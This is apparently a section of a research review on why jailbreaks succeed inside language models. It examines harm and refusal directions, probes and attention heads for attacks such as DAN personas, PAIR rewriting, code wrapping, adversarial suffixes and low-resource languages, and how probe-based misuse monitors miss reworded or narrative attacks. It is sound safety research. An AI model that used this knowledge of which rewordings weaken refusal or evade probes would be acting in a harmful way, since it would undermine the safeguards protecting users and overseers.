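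*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared harmful prompts with harmless ones that closely matched them in structure and length. Across 18 languages and three models, its probes still detected harm well in most languages, including several where refusal often failed. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' AUC fell close to chance in the later layers. This suggests that models really can fail to recognise harm in the languages they know least. The compliance rates for these languages may overstate the danger, because the study counted a reply as a success if it passed basic checks and wasn't a refusal, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

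The disconnection account has more support in languages a model was trained to handle. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. In a middle layer, harm directions from English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65 per cent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of harmless ones. They conclude that the model detects the harm in these languages and that the failure to refuse arises later.

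Their measurements suggest that detection is weaker too. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indian languages, so the signal was about 60 to 67 per cent as strong. Strengthening it helped, as expected if it had been too weak to trigger refusal. The model may therefore recognise the harm in these languages, but too weakly to refuse as reliably as in English.

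## Do different rewordings fail in the same way inside the model?

Most studies so far examine one kind of rewording, each with its own models, token positions and way of measuring harm. An apparent difference between role-play and translation, for example, could therefore come from differences in method. A few studies measure many kinds of jailbreak in the same way, which makes the results easier to compare. Their conclusions still differ on whether jailbreaks share a mechanism, partly because "harmfulness" refers to different signals in different studies.

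### A signal that most attacks lower

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. The types included personas, adversarial suffixes, fixed answer formats and distracting extra tasks. Most of the tests used four models that are easy to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

For each type of jailbreak, the team subtracted the activation for the plain request from the activation for its jailbroken version, at the end of the prompt in a middle layer, and averaged the differences. The average cosine between the resulting "jailbreak vectors" ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and its own part, with all these parts at right angles to each other, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length, so about half to two thirds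 of what a jailbreak adds would be common to all types.

Each type's vector also worked against other types of jailbreak. When the team subtracted any one of these vectors while a model processed successful jailbreaks of every type, the success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 14 per cent. Subtracting a random vector lowered it to between 57 and 71 per cent.

To see what the shared part might be, the team computed a harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of their words. Successful jailbreaks had a lower cosine with this vector in most models, though the drop was much smaller in MPT. The team then removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded.

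| Model | Whole vector | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 58 | 80 |

Removing the harmfulness direction reduced the vectors' advantage over a random vector by about 70 per cent in Vicuna and Llama 2, by about half in Qwen and by almost nothing in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work mostly, but not only, by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness.

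The evidence about cause is weaker than it looks in the table. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness amounts to adding harmfulness, and the team showed that adding harmfulness makes these models refuse even harmless questions. The subtraction could therefore restore refusals regardless of what the jailbreak had done. The repair experiment on role-play had the same problem.

Attacks that lowered harmfulness more did not consistently work more often. Two types, "distractors" and "poems", lowered it most, yet "poems", which asks the model to write poems rather than putting the request itself into verse, succeeded on only 33 per cent of requests in Vicuna 13B. One persona prompt lowered harmfulness less in Qwen and succeeded on 96 per cent.

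That mismatch can't show that there is a second mechanism, because the team measured the drop only in attempts that succeeded. Suppose a model refuses when a signal exceeds 2, and every plain request has a signal of 4. Attack A lowers the signal by 3 for a third of requests and by 1 for the rest, while attack B lowers it by 2.2 for all of them. A succeeds only a third of the time and B always succeeds, yet A has the bigger average drop among successes, 3 compared with 2.2, even though the signal alone determines whether the model refuses. Comparing successes with failures of the same attack would be a better test.

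### Why this doesn't contradict the separate harm signal

Zhao and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal largely in place, which seems to conflict with Ball's result. Most of the conflict arises because the teams measured at different positions. Both call the position the end of the instruction, but in the first version of their paper, Ball and colleagues (2024) specify the "end of instruction" tag, a template token that follows the request. Zhao's team measured refusal, not harm, at the template tokens, so what Ball's team calls harmfulness is close to what Zhao's team calls refusal. Both teams found that jailbreaks lower it.

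Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the prompt's tokens, which should depend less on the tag. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT, as we would expect if part of the original drop came from a weaker refusal signal. But they didn't vanish, so the harmfulness signal probably weakened somewhat too.

The choice of layer also matters. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The two are closest around layer 12 of 32 and farthest apart in layers 20 to 28. Ball's team worked about halfway up each model, where a reading may mix the two signals. The pattern is different in Qwen2.5 7B, where the cosine between the directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle.

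The teams also built their directions from different contrasts. Ball's harmless questions are rewrites of the harmful ones, so the contrast cancels out much of the wording. Zhao's team used separate sets of harmful and harmless requests, and scored each jailbreak by which set it was closer to. A harm score that falls from 0.5 to 0.2 is correctly described as reduced in Ball's analysis and as not reversed in Zhao's.

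### Do all attacks have something in common?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Ball's. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which attempts would succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were over 80 per cent accurate in three models and at least 70 per cent accurate in the other two. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy was mostly below 70 per cent, and individual probes often did worse than guessing.

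The paper concludes that jailbreaks exploit different features, though it acknowledges that there could be a universal feature its probes can't detect. A simpler explanation for the poor transfer is that a probe can predict success by recognising which method produced the prompt, since some methods work much better than others. In Llama-3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the best one 40 per cent. A probe that had learned to recognise methods would fail on an unfamiliar one even if every method weakened the same signal. It could also do worse than guessing, because the methods left out of training were the most successful ones, and it would predict failure for a new prompt that resembled the weak methods.

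Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change activations. Non-linear probes, which can represent more than a single direction, raised and lowered the rate of harmful answers more effectively than linear ones. This suggests that a single direction doesn't capture everything that affects whether the model gives a harmful answer. But the non-linear method adapted its change to each activation, while the linear one made the same change every time, which may explain some of the advantage.

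Ball's and Kirch's results are compatible if each jailbreak has a part it shares with others and a part specific to it. Half to two thirds of each jailbreak vector is shared, which leaves a lot that is specific, and a probe trained on particular methods might rely on the specific part. *TERM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1 8B, where families of jailbreaks occupy several regions of activation space and some overlap with harmless prompts. However, those activations come from the first few steps of the answer, so they partly reflect what the model is writing.

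The same rewording may also work differently in different models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) applied nine transformations to requests and examined cases where the most likely first token of the answer carried a high risk of harm. In Gemma 4, 76 per cent of these tokens were not among the model's 100 most likely first tokens for the original request. In Qwen 3.8, 57 per cent were already available for the original request but became risky only after the transformation. The paper reports these patterns in the output but makes no claim about their internal cause.

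### Persona, rewriting and code

*HARC* measures both signals for three kinds of jailbreak. DAN gives the model a persona that ignores its rules. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until it works. CodeAttack places the request inside a programming task. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1 8B, successful prompts of the three kinds had these readings:

| Rewording | Harm signal at end of request | Refusal signal at start of response |
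|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | Below zero | High |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Like harmless requests | Like harmless requests |

The persona result fits the disconnection account and agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements of role-play. The code result fits the recognition-failure account. Semantic rewriting fits neither, because both accounts predict a weak refusal signal.

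Some of this pattern may come from the last token of the request. The team computed the harmfulness direction from 300 commands in AdvBench and 300 ordinary prompts from a different dataset, UltraChat. AdvBench commands generally don't end with a full stop, whereas chat prompts and machine-written rewrites usually end with punctuation. A persona prompt often ends with the plain request, so the request's last token stays the same. These differences alone would push the harm reading up for DAN and down for PAIR. The paper's layer profile supports this explanation. PAIR's reading is below zero at almost every layer and is among its lowest in layers 0 to 4, where an activation still mostly reflects the token itself rather than the meaning of the request.

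The harm signal for plain harmful requests and DAN appears from about layer 12, after the model has processed the context, so punctuation can't explain all the readings. This makes the high reading for DAN more trustworthy than the negative one for PAIR.

The three patterns also carry over only partly to Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack again looks harmless before the answer begins. For DAN and PAIR, the paper's appendix reports moderate to high readings on both directions, but a later passage gives PAIR a negative harm reading in both models. If the first account is right, PAIR succeeds on Qwen even though both signals are present.

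### A high refusal signal without a refusal

If the projection onto the refusal direction decides whether a model refuses, PAIR should fail. The direction measured at layer 27 may be the wrong one. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the network when they chose refusal directions, and layer 27 of 32 falls in that part.

But some successful attacks also produce high refusal readings at earlier layers. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B with several types of attack, including PAIR and adversarial suffixes. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attack, which left 176 and 378 pairs from about 10,000 attempts. In these pairs, activation along the refusal direction remained substantial in the middle layers.

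Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction back to individual attention heads. Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed to refusal for plain harmful requests but not for attacks. Others, in the middle layers, stayed active during attacks or became more active. Suppressing eight of the first kind made the model answer over 95 per cent of the requests it had refused. A small part of the refusal mechanism can therefore fail and change the outcome while other parts still signal refusal, as in the earlier example with components A and B. Suppressing these eight heads is one way to cause this failure, but Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may work in other ways.

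A second explanation is that something else outweighs the refusal signal. In *JailbreakScope* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. In each model, they identified the attention head that pushed most strongly towards refusal words and the one that pushed most strongly towards words of agreement. The table shows both heads' activity in Llama-2 7B, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's level on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's level on harmless ones.

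| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Code and encryption (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Automatically evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
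| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

PAIR leaves the refusal head fully active but also switches on the agreement head. *JailbreakScope* states that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components, but the table contradicts this for PAIR and adversarial suffixes in this model. The table also shows no sign of agreement in the last two attacks. The attacks therefore affect even these two heads in different ways.

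The paper also reports that the balance between the two heads correlates with a probe's safety score for the prompt, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.79. This is limited evidence, because the team found the heads by using words that the probe's own direction promotes, such as "Sure" and "Sorry". The probe also reads the last token of the prompt, so it probably measures something close to refusal rather than the "harmfulness perception" the paper describes.

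A third explanation is that the model does begin to refuse. With some jailbreaks, He and colleagues observed replies that open with an apology and then give the harmful answer. In one such reply, which they followed token by token, the refusal head was active during the apology and faded as the answer began. For the PAIR prompts they decoded, refusal words were still the most likely first words in the last layer. A judge that reads the whole reply counts such a reply as a successful attack, although the refusal signal correctly predicted how it would begin. Counting how many successful PAIR replies in *HARC* open with a refusal would show how much of that paper's puzzle this explains.

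These findings don't contradict the 2024 result, which concerned interventions and doesn't imply that a naturally high projection guarantees refusal when other signals are also present. One could test whether it does by giving each rewritten prompt exactly the same projection as its plain version, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* transfers projections between models from different training runs. If the model still answered, something other than this projection would be determining whether it refuses.

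### Harm signals during the answer

Chua and colleagues also looked for harm and refusal signals while the model writes. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer. Benign answers, with average $\bar h_{\text{benign}}$, responded to safe prompts. Refusals gave $\bar h_{\text{refusal}}$. To obtain harmful answers, with average $\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$, the team ablated the refusal direction so that the model would comply. The two new directions are the differences

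$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

each scaled to length 1. In Llama, they point roughly the same way as the corresponding directions from the prompt. In Qwen the match is weaker, with cosines of about 0.3 at layer 27.

In both models, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts had strong readings on both new directions. This was true even of PAIR answers in Llama, where the harm signal had been below zero before the answer. CodeAttack answers had moderate harm readings. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it, "even when it failed to recognize the input as harmful", but that the refusal signal then comes too late to change the answer.

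This signal may come from the harmful answer itself, even if the model hadn't detected the harm in the request from the start. After 32 tokens, the answer may already be explicitly harmful, and the direction was built to distinguish harmful answers from benign ones. The same signal might appear if a model only read the passage. Claude 3.5 Haiku's harm features likewise became active only after the model had written the weapon's name.

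However, the reported geometry suggests that the signal reflects more than harmful text. At layer 27, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions computed from responses is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals, so a positive cosine means that refusals score higher on the harm direction than harmful answers do. For example, suppose benign answers average (0, 0), harmful answers (4, 0) and refusals (7, 3). The harm direction is then the first axis, and its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.7. Refusals score 7 for harm, compared with 4 for harmful answers. A short refusal contains hardly any harmful text, so its high score must come either from the request, which the model can still attend to, or from refusal itself. If it comes from refusal itself, "harm" is a poor name for the direction.

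Another weakness of the comparison between attacks is that the team took each category's reading at the token where it peaked. This raises every score, and the peak could come from a brief apology or warning in an otherwise harmful answer. That might also explain why successful jailbreaks score highly for refusal on a direction that should give harmful answers low scores.

Two simple experiments would help. The first would measure the signal at the first few tokens, before the answer contains anything harmful. The second would place the same harmful passage after a harmful request and after a harmless one, so that only the request differs. If the signal is the same in both cases, the model is responding to the passage alone.

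A model's internal harm signal can be accurate enough to detect attacks without giving precise control over refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the study of forced openings, a monitor that read this signal during the response caught every attacked harmful prompt in Qwen2.5 1.5B without a false alarm. At its best settings, adding the harm direction at every response token restored refusal for 71 to 83 per cent of the harmful prompts but also made the model refuse 40 to 50 per cent of harmless ones.

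### Training the signals to rise together

If jailbreaks succeed because one signal is low while the other is high, training a model to raise both should help. *HARC* does this by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine with the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine with the refusal direction at the start of the response. The penalties are

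$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. On harmful prompts, training therefore pushes both cosines up to at least 0.5, and on harmless ones it pushes them down to zero. The same penalties apply to the two response directions. A further term rewards the model for writing a refusal to harmful prompts, and another, with ten times the weight, keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to what they were.

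The table gives the attack scores before and after training.

| Attack | Llama-3.1 8B before | After | Qwen2.5 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code (CodeAttack) | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

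The averages fell by factors of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the average fell from 0.618 to 0.064. Refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark also fell, from 11 to 4 per cent in Llama and from 9 to 3 per cent in Qwen, and general abilities barely changed. The paper calls the averages attack success rates, but they are a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.43 could mean that the model fully answered 43 per cent of the requests or that it half-answered most of them.

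A successful repair supports the diagnosis only if it works through the diagnosed mechanism, and much of the improvement doesn't depend on that mechanism. The team also trained versions of both models with only the refusal-writing term and the term that protects harmless answers. Across PAIR, persuasion and code, this lowered Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, while the full method lowered it to 0.120. About 70 per cent of the improvement in Llama, and about half in Qwen, therefore came without any penalty on the harm and refusal signals.

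The penalties also don't enforce the link between harm and refusal that the method is named after. Each penalty is a sum of separate terms for harm and refusal, and neither term depends on the other signal. Training could therefore lower the attack scores by strengthening refusal alone, without any contribution from the harm terms. Training a version with only the refusal terms would test this, and so would training one with random directions.

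The paper reports no attack score for DAN, the attack that best matches the disconnection account. DAN was one of the three attacks in the diagnosis, and after training, its prompts moved towards the plain harmful ones on both signals. Without a score, it's unknown whether the model also refused more of those prompts.

The better evidence for the diagnosis is that the repair helped least with code, where the model had neither signal beforehand. Chua and colleagues explain that the penalty can only amplify a signal that already exists, because its gradient (the size of the correction that training makes) shrinks when an activation has no component along the direction. That is not how a cosine behaves. For an activation $h$ and a unit direction $v$ with cosine $c$, the gradient of the cosine has length

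$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h, v) \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest when $c = 0$. If the training data had included code prompts, the penalty would have pushed hard on them. The team trained on existing sets of harmful requests and did not add CodeAttack prompts, so the more likely problem is that the training didn't generalise to code.

Results from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, also support this reading. It lowered Llama's code score from 0.350 to 0.157 without using either direction, and to 0.060 when applied after HARC. In Qwen, it had little effect on the code score when used alone (0.397), but the combination lowered the score to 0.190. Safety training can therefore reduce the success of code attacks even when the harm signal is missing before the answer.

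## Can a probe show that a model recognises harm?

Most of the evidence that a model still represents the harm in a reworded request comes from a probe, or from a direction that researchers use as one. Either can pick up differences in vocabulary, grammar or punctuation instead of harm, and rewording can change all of these. A probe can therefore miss harm that the model still represents, or give a positive result because of a style that harmless requests can also have.

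### What the probes had learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations at the final prompt token in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same sources, but on unfamiliar datasets it fell by what the paper summarises as 15 to 99 percentage points.

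The probes' accuracy fell much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. On Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, it fell by only 4 to 21 points. On the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench it fell by 56 to 99 points, and one probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as harmless, regardless of content.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not activations, scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the familiar data. If words alone can separate the datasets, a probe's high accuracy is no evidence that it has detected anything beyond wording.

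Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same prompts with a different sentence structure, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly. They also misclassified as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in killing a Python process. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns and trigger words" rather than harm.

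The evidence for trigger words is straightforward, but the evidence for sentence patterns has a gap. The team asked GPT-4o for innocent words that sound like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb". Some of the resulting sentences must have read oddly, and rephrasing them would have removed the oddness along with the pattern. The team also rephrased only the harmless versions, so they couldn't check whether the probes would still flag the harmful originals after rephrasing.

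A less prominent result supports their conclusion better. Probes on the first layer reached 94 to 98 per cent accuracy on familiar data in the three models tested. After one layer, the activation at the last token still mostly reflects that token, so the datasets must differ in something as simple as how their prompts end.

These results don't show that the models fail to recognise harm. When the team asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, they classified at least 96.5 per cent correctly in every dataset. A low probe reading on a reworded request is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the harm. The direct question isn't decisive either, because it prompts the model to assess harm, which the model might not do when it only receives the request.

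### Ranking and thresholds

Each of the unfamiliar test sets contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on a set is the share of its prompts that fall on the correct side of a cut-off fixed during training. This accuracy can drop sharply even if the probe's scores still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

The usual measure of separation is the AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, with ties counting as half.

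Suppose every harmful request written in plain prose scores 3, every harmless one scores 1, and the probe flags anything above 2. The table shows how three invented changes of style could affect the probe's results.

| Style | Harmful score | Harmless score | AUROC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 3 | 1 | 1 | All | None |
| Verse, lowers every score by 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | None | None |
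| Role-play, raises every score by 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | All | All |
| Jailbreak template, makes every score 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | All | All |

The probe scores every harmful poem above every harmless one, and a cut-off of 0.5 would sort them all correctly. In that sense, the model still recognises harm in verse. But every harmful poem scores below the cut-off that marked harm in prose, so the probe flags none of them. If the model's refusal depends on a similar fixed level, the model will answer the poems.

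The last two rows show why a study also needs harmless requests in the same style. The probe flags every harmful request in both rows, but its results on harmless requests show that it can't distinguish them from harmful ones in the template, and can do so in role-play only with a higher cut-off.

A shifted cut-off can't fully explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found. The Gemma probe that flagged none of the HarmBench prompts flagged 10 per cent of the harmless Dolly prompts. Those Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so any cut-off low enough to flag a HarmBench prompt would flag them too.

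Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both kinds of failure. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words, then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. A cut-off that caught 90 per cent of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of those in OR-Bench. The AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. A new cut-off would catch some of the missed prompts, but the lower AUROC means that the probes were also worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

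Tsatsos also trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts. The best reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.64 on OR-Bench, where one probe was only 0.03 ahead. The probes picked up something this classifier missed, but how much depended on the test set. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

The comparison by Mishra and colleagues bears more directly on changes of style. At its published cut-off, Latent Guard did little better than chance at telling harmful from harmless requests in the same kind of jailbreak wrapping, and its scores for the two overlapped too much for a new cut-off to help. They also trained linear probes on activations at the end of the request, using 2,000 examples of each kind. Overall, the probes were about as good as classifiers using sentence embeddings, which are numerical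 summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model. But on persuasion prompts the probes' AUROC was 0.11 higher, and they did better in all 15 models. This is some of the best evidence that activations contain information about harm that a general summary of the text doesn't capture.

A probe can also track harm more closely than it tracks alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a test that varied the two separately. Harmful prompts had an average probe score of 0.98 with either alarming or plain wording, while harmless prompts averaged 0.23 with alarming wording and 0.04 with plain wording.

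### A stable direction that depends on the method

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, gives a more favourable picture of probes. The study used 12 small models, three from each of four families: a base model, a chat model and a chat model with the refusal direction edited out of its weights. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982. It also distinguished HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts, which were not used in the fitting, from ordinary instructions, with average AUROCs of about 0.96.

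The probe's AUROC in the models with refusal removed was within 0.003 of its AUROC in the ordinary chat models. A probe can therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the model can no longer use that difference to refuse. This agrees with the fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues and extends the finding to more model families.

Differences in method may explain why these results look so much better than those in *False Sense of Security*. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation. Otherwise, the full stop alone would have separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. The results are also reported as AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed cut-off.

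The third difference is grammar. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, both of which contain instructions. Wang and colleagues paired Alpaca with datasets such as ForbiddenQuestions, which, as its name suggests, contains questions. A probe trained on that pair could learn to tell questions from commands, and would then classify AdvBench's harmful commands as harmless. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, grammar caused part of the collapse they measured by affecting the probe rather than the model.

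Llorente-Saguer's direction has therefore passed a test on new datasets, but the paper lists harmful prompts in varied styles, other languages and adversarial suffixes among the untested conditions. It compares the direction with large safety classifiers that read the text, but not with a simple word-based classifier trained on the same prompts, so some of the signal could still come from vocabulary.

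Even with the same model and layer, the direction depends on how one reads the activations. One method took the highest value in each dimension across the tokens of the prompt. Another read only the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues look for the refusal direction. In the four chat models, the resulting directions were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine of about 0.3. After Llorente-Saguer removed the template-token direction from the activations, the first method still detected harm almost as well as before.

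The two directions are nearly perpendicular, but each separated harmful from harmless prompts well even on the activations used by the other method, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Both can therefore "detect harm", so the angle between them doesn't establish that one represents harm and the other refusal. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method, which isn't necessarily the feature the model uses.

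The angle between two directions also poorly predicts whether a probe still works. Tsatsos applied probes from base models to chat and reasoning models trained from them, in which the harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. On XSTest, the AUROC never fell by more than 0.011. A linear probe responds only to changes along its direction, so activations can move far in other directions without affecting its score.

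A larger turn can reduce detection while leaving the ranking mostly intact. In Gemma 3, chat training turned Llorente-Saguer's harm direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 in the chat model, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it detected only 17.5 per cent of harmful prompts. The chat model's own direction detected 75.1 per cent, which shows that the harm signal had moved. The base model's direction alone could have suggested that the signal had largely disappeared. A change of style could likewise reduce detection by a direction fitted to plain requests, even if the harm signal remained.

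### Following the signal through the layers

Most of these probes read a single layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead followed the signal through every layer of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each layer $l$, they computed a harm direction

$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\big(\mu_l^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_l^{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

where the two $\mu$ terms are average activations and $S_l$ measures how much prompts of the same kind vary. This is a difference in means that gives less weight to the ways in which prompts vary for other reasons. They then measured the cosine between $v_l$ and the activation at the last token.

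In Llama-3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts stays near zero for roughly the first eight layers, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or higher. For harmless prompts, it stays flat or fluctuates around zero. A small classifier called HERALD uses seven features of this curve, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the layer where it first becomes high. On OLMo2 7B, HERALD reached an average F1 score of 89.3 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms.

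The shape of the curve adds fairly little. According to the slides for *HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), the final value alone gives 87.8 on the same model. Replacing every harm direction with a random one still gives between 77 and 80, depending on the model, which means that much of the score doesn't require a harm direction.

The team fitted a new direction at every layer to separate the same two groups of prompts, so the rising curve shows how strongly prompts align with each layer's best separating direction. It doesn't establish that the model gradually recognises harm, because this alignment could improve with depth even if no single harm signal is growing.

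The results for jailbreaks suggest that style contributes. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute HERALD's success on jailbreaks to their hidden intent, which emerges gradually. Yet jailbreaks have the earliest onset of any category they report, at about layer 7, compared with layer 19 for social stereotypes. They also say that layers this early mainly process surface form. The directions may therefore be responding to a jailbreak's style before the model represents what it asks for.

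Harmless requests in the same jailbreak style would help to test this. If their curves also rose at layer 7, the early signal would reflect style. If their curves then fell back while those for harmful requests stayed high, the model would have separated style from harm in later layers. The same comparison for poems and role-play could show whether the harm signal never forms or forms and then fades.

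### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies now use probes to detect misuse and have tested them on far more varied inputs than most academic studies have. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each of three detectors missed, with settings fixed in advance. "Selected probe" is the design the team chose for further tests, and the last column shows the results when Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and classifies the text.

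| Form of attack | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Spread over several turns | 63 | 26 | 14 |
| Buried in very long text | 99 | 3 | 6 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70 | 2 | 9 |
| Rewritten as a narrative | 48 | 42 | 21 |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short attack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code barely changes the result. The selected probe uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, which almost solves the problem. The linear probe's 99 per cent miss rate therefore came from averaging, and is not evidence about whether Gemini represented the attack as harmful.

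The selected probe did worst on the narratives, which are the closest to a change of style. An automatic check confirmed that the model's responses to them were harmful, so the rewriting hadn't made the requests innocent. But a probe with the same basic design and a different rule for combining scores across tokens missed only 23 per cent of them. It also raised more false alarms on legitimate security questions (13 per cent compared with 7), so some of the gain may come from flagging more prompts overall. Even so, a detector's failure on a narrative may depend more on the detector's design than on what the model represents.

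Activations can also provide information that text classifiers miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate classifier. On jailbreak attempts, a probe and a separate classifier had less overlap in their errors than two separate classifiers did. This makes the combination useful, but the result doesn't show what the extra information is.

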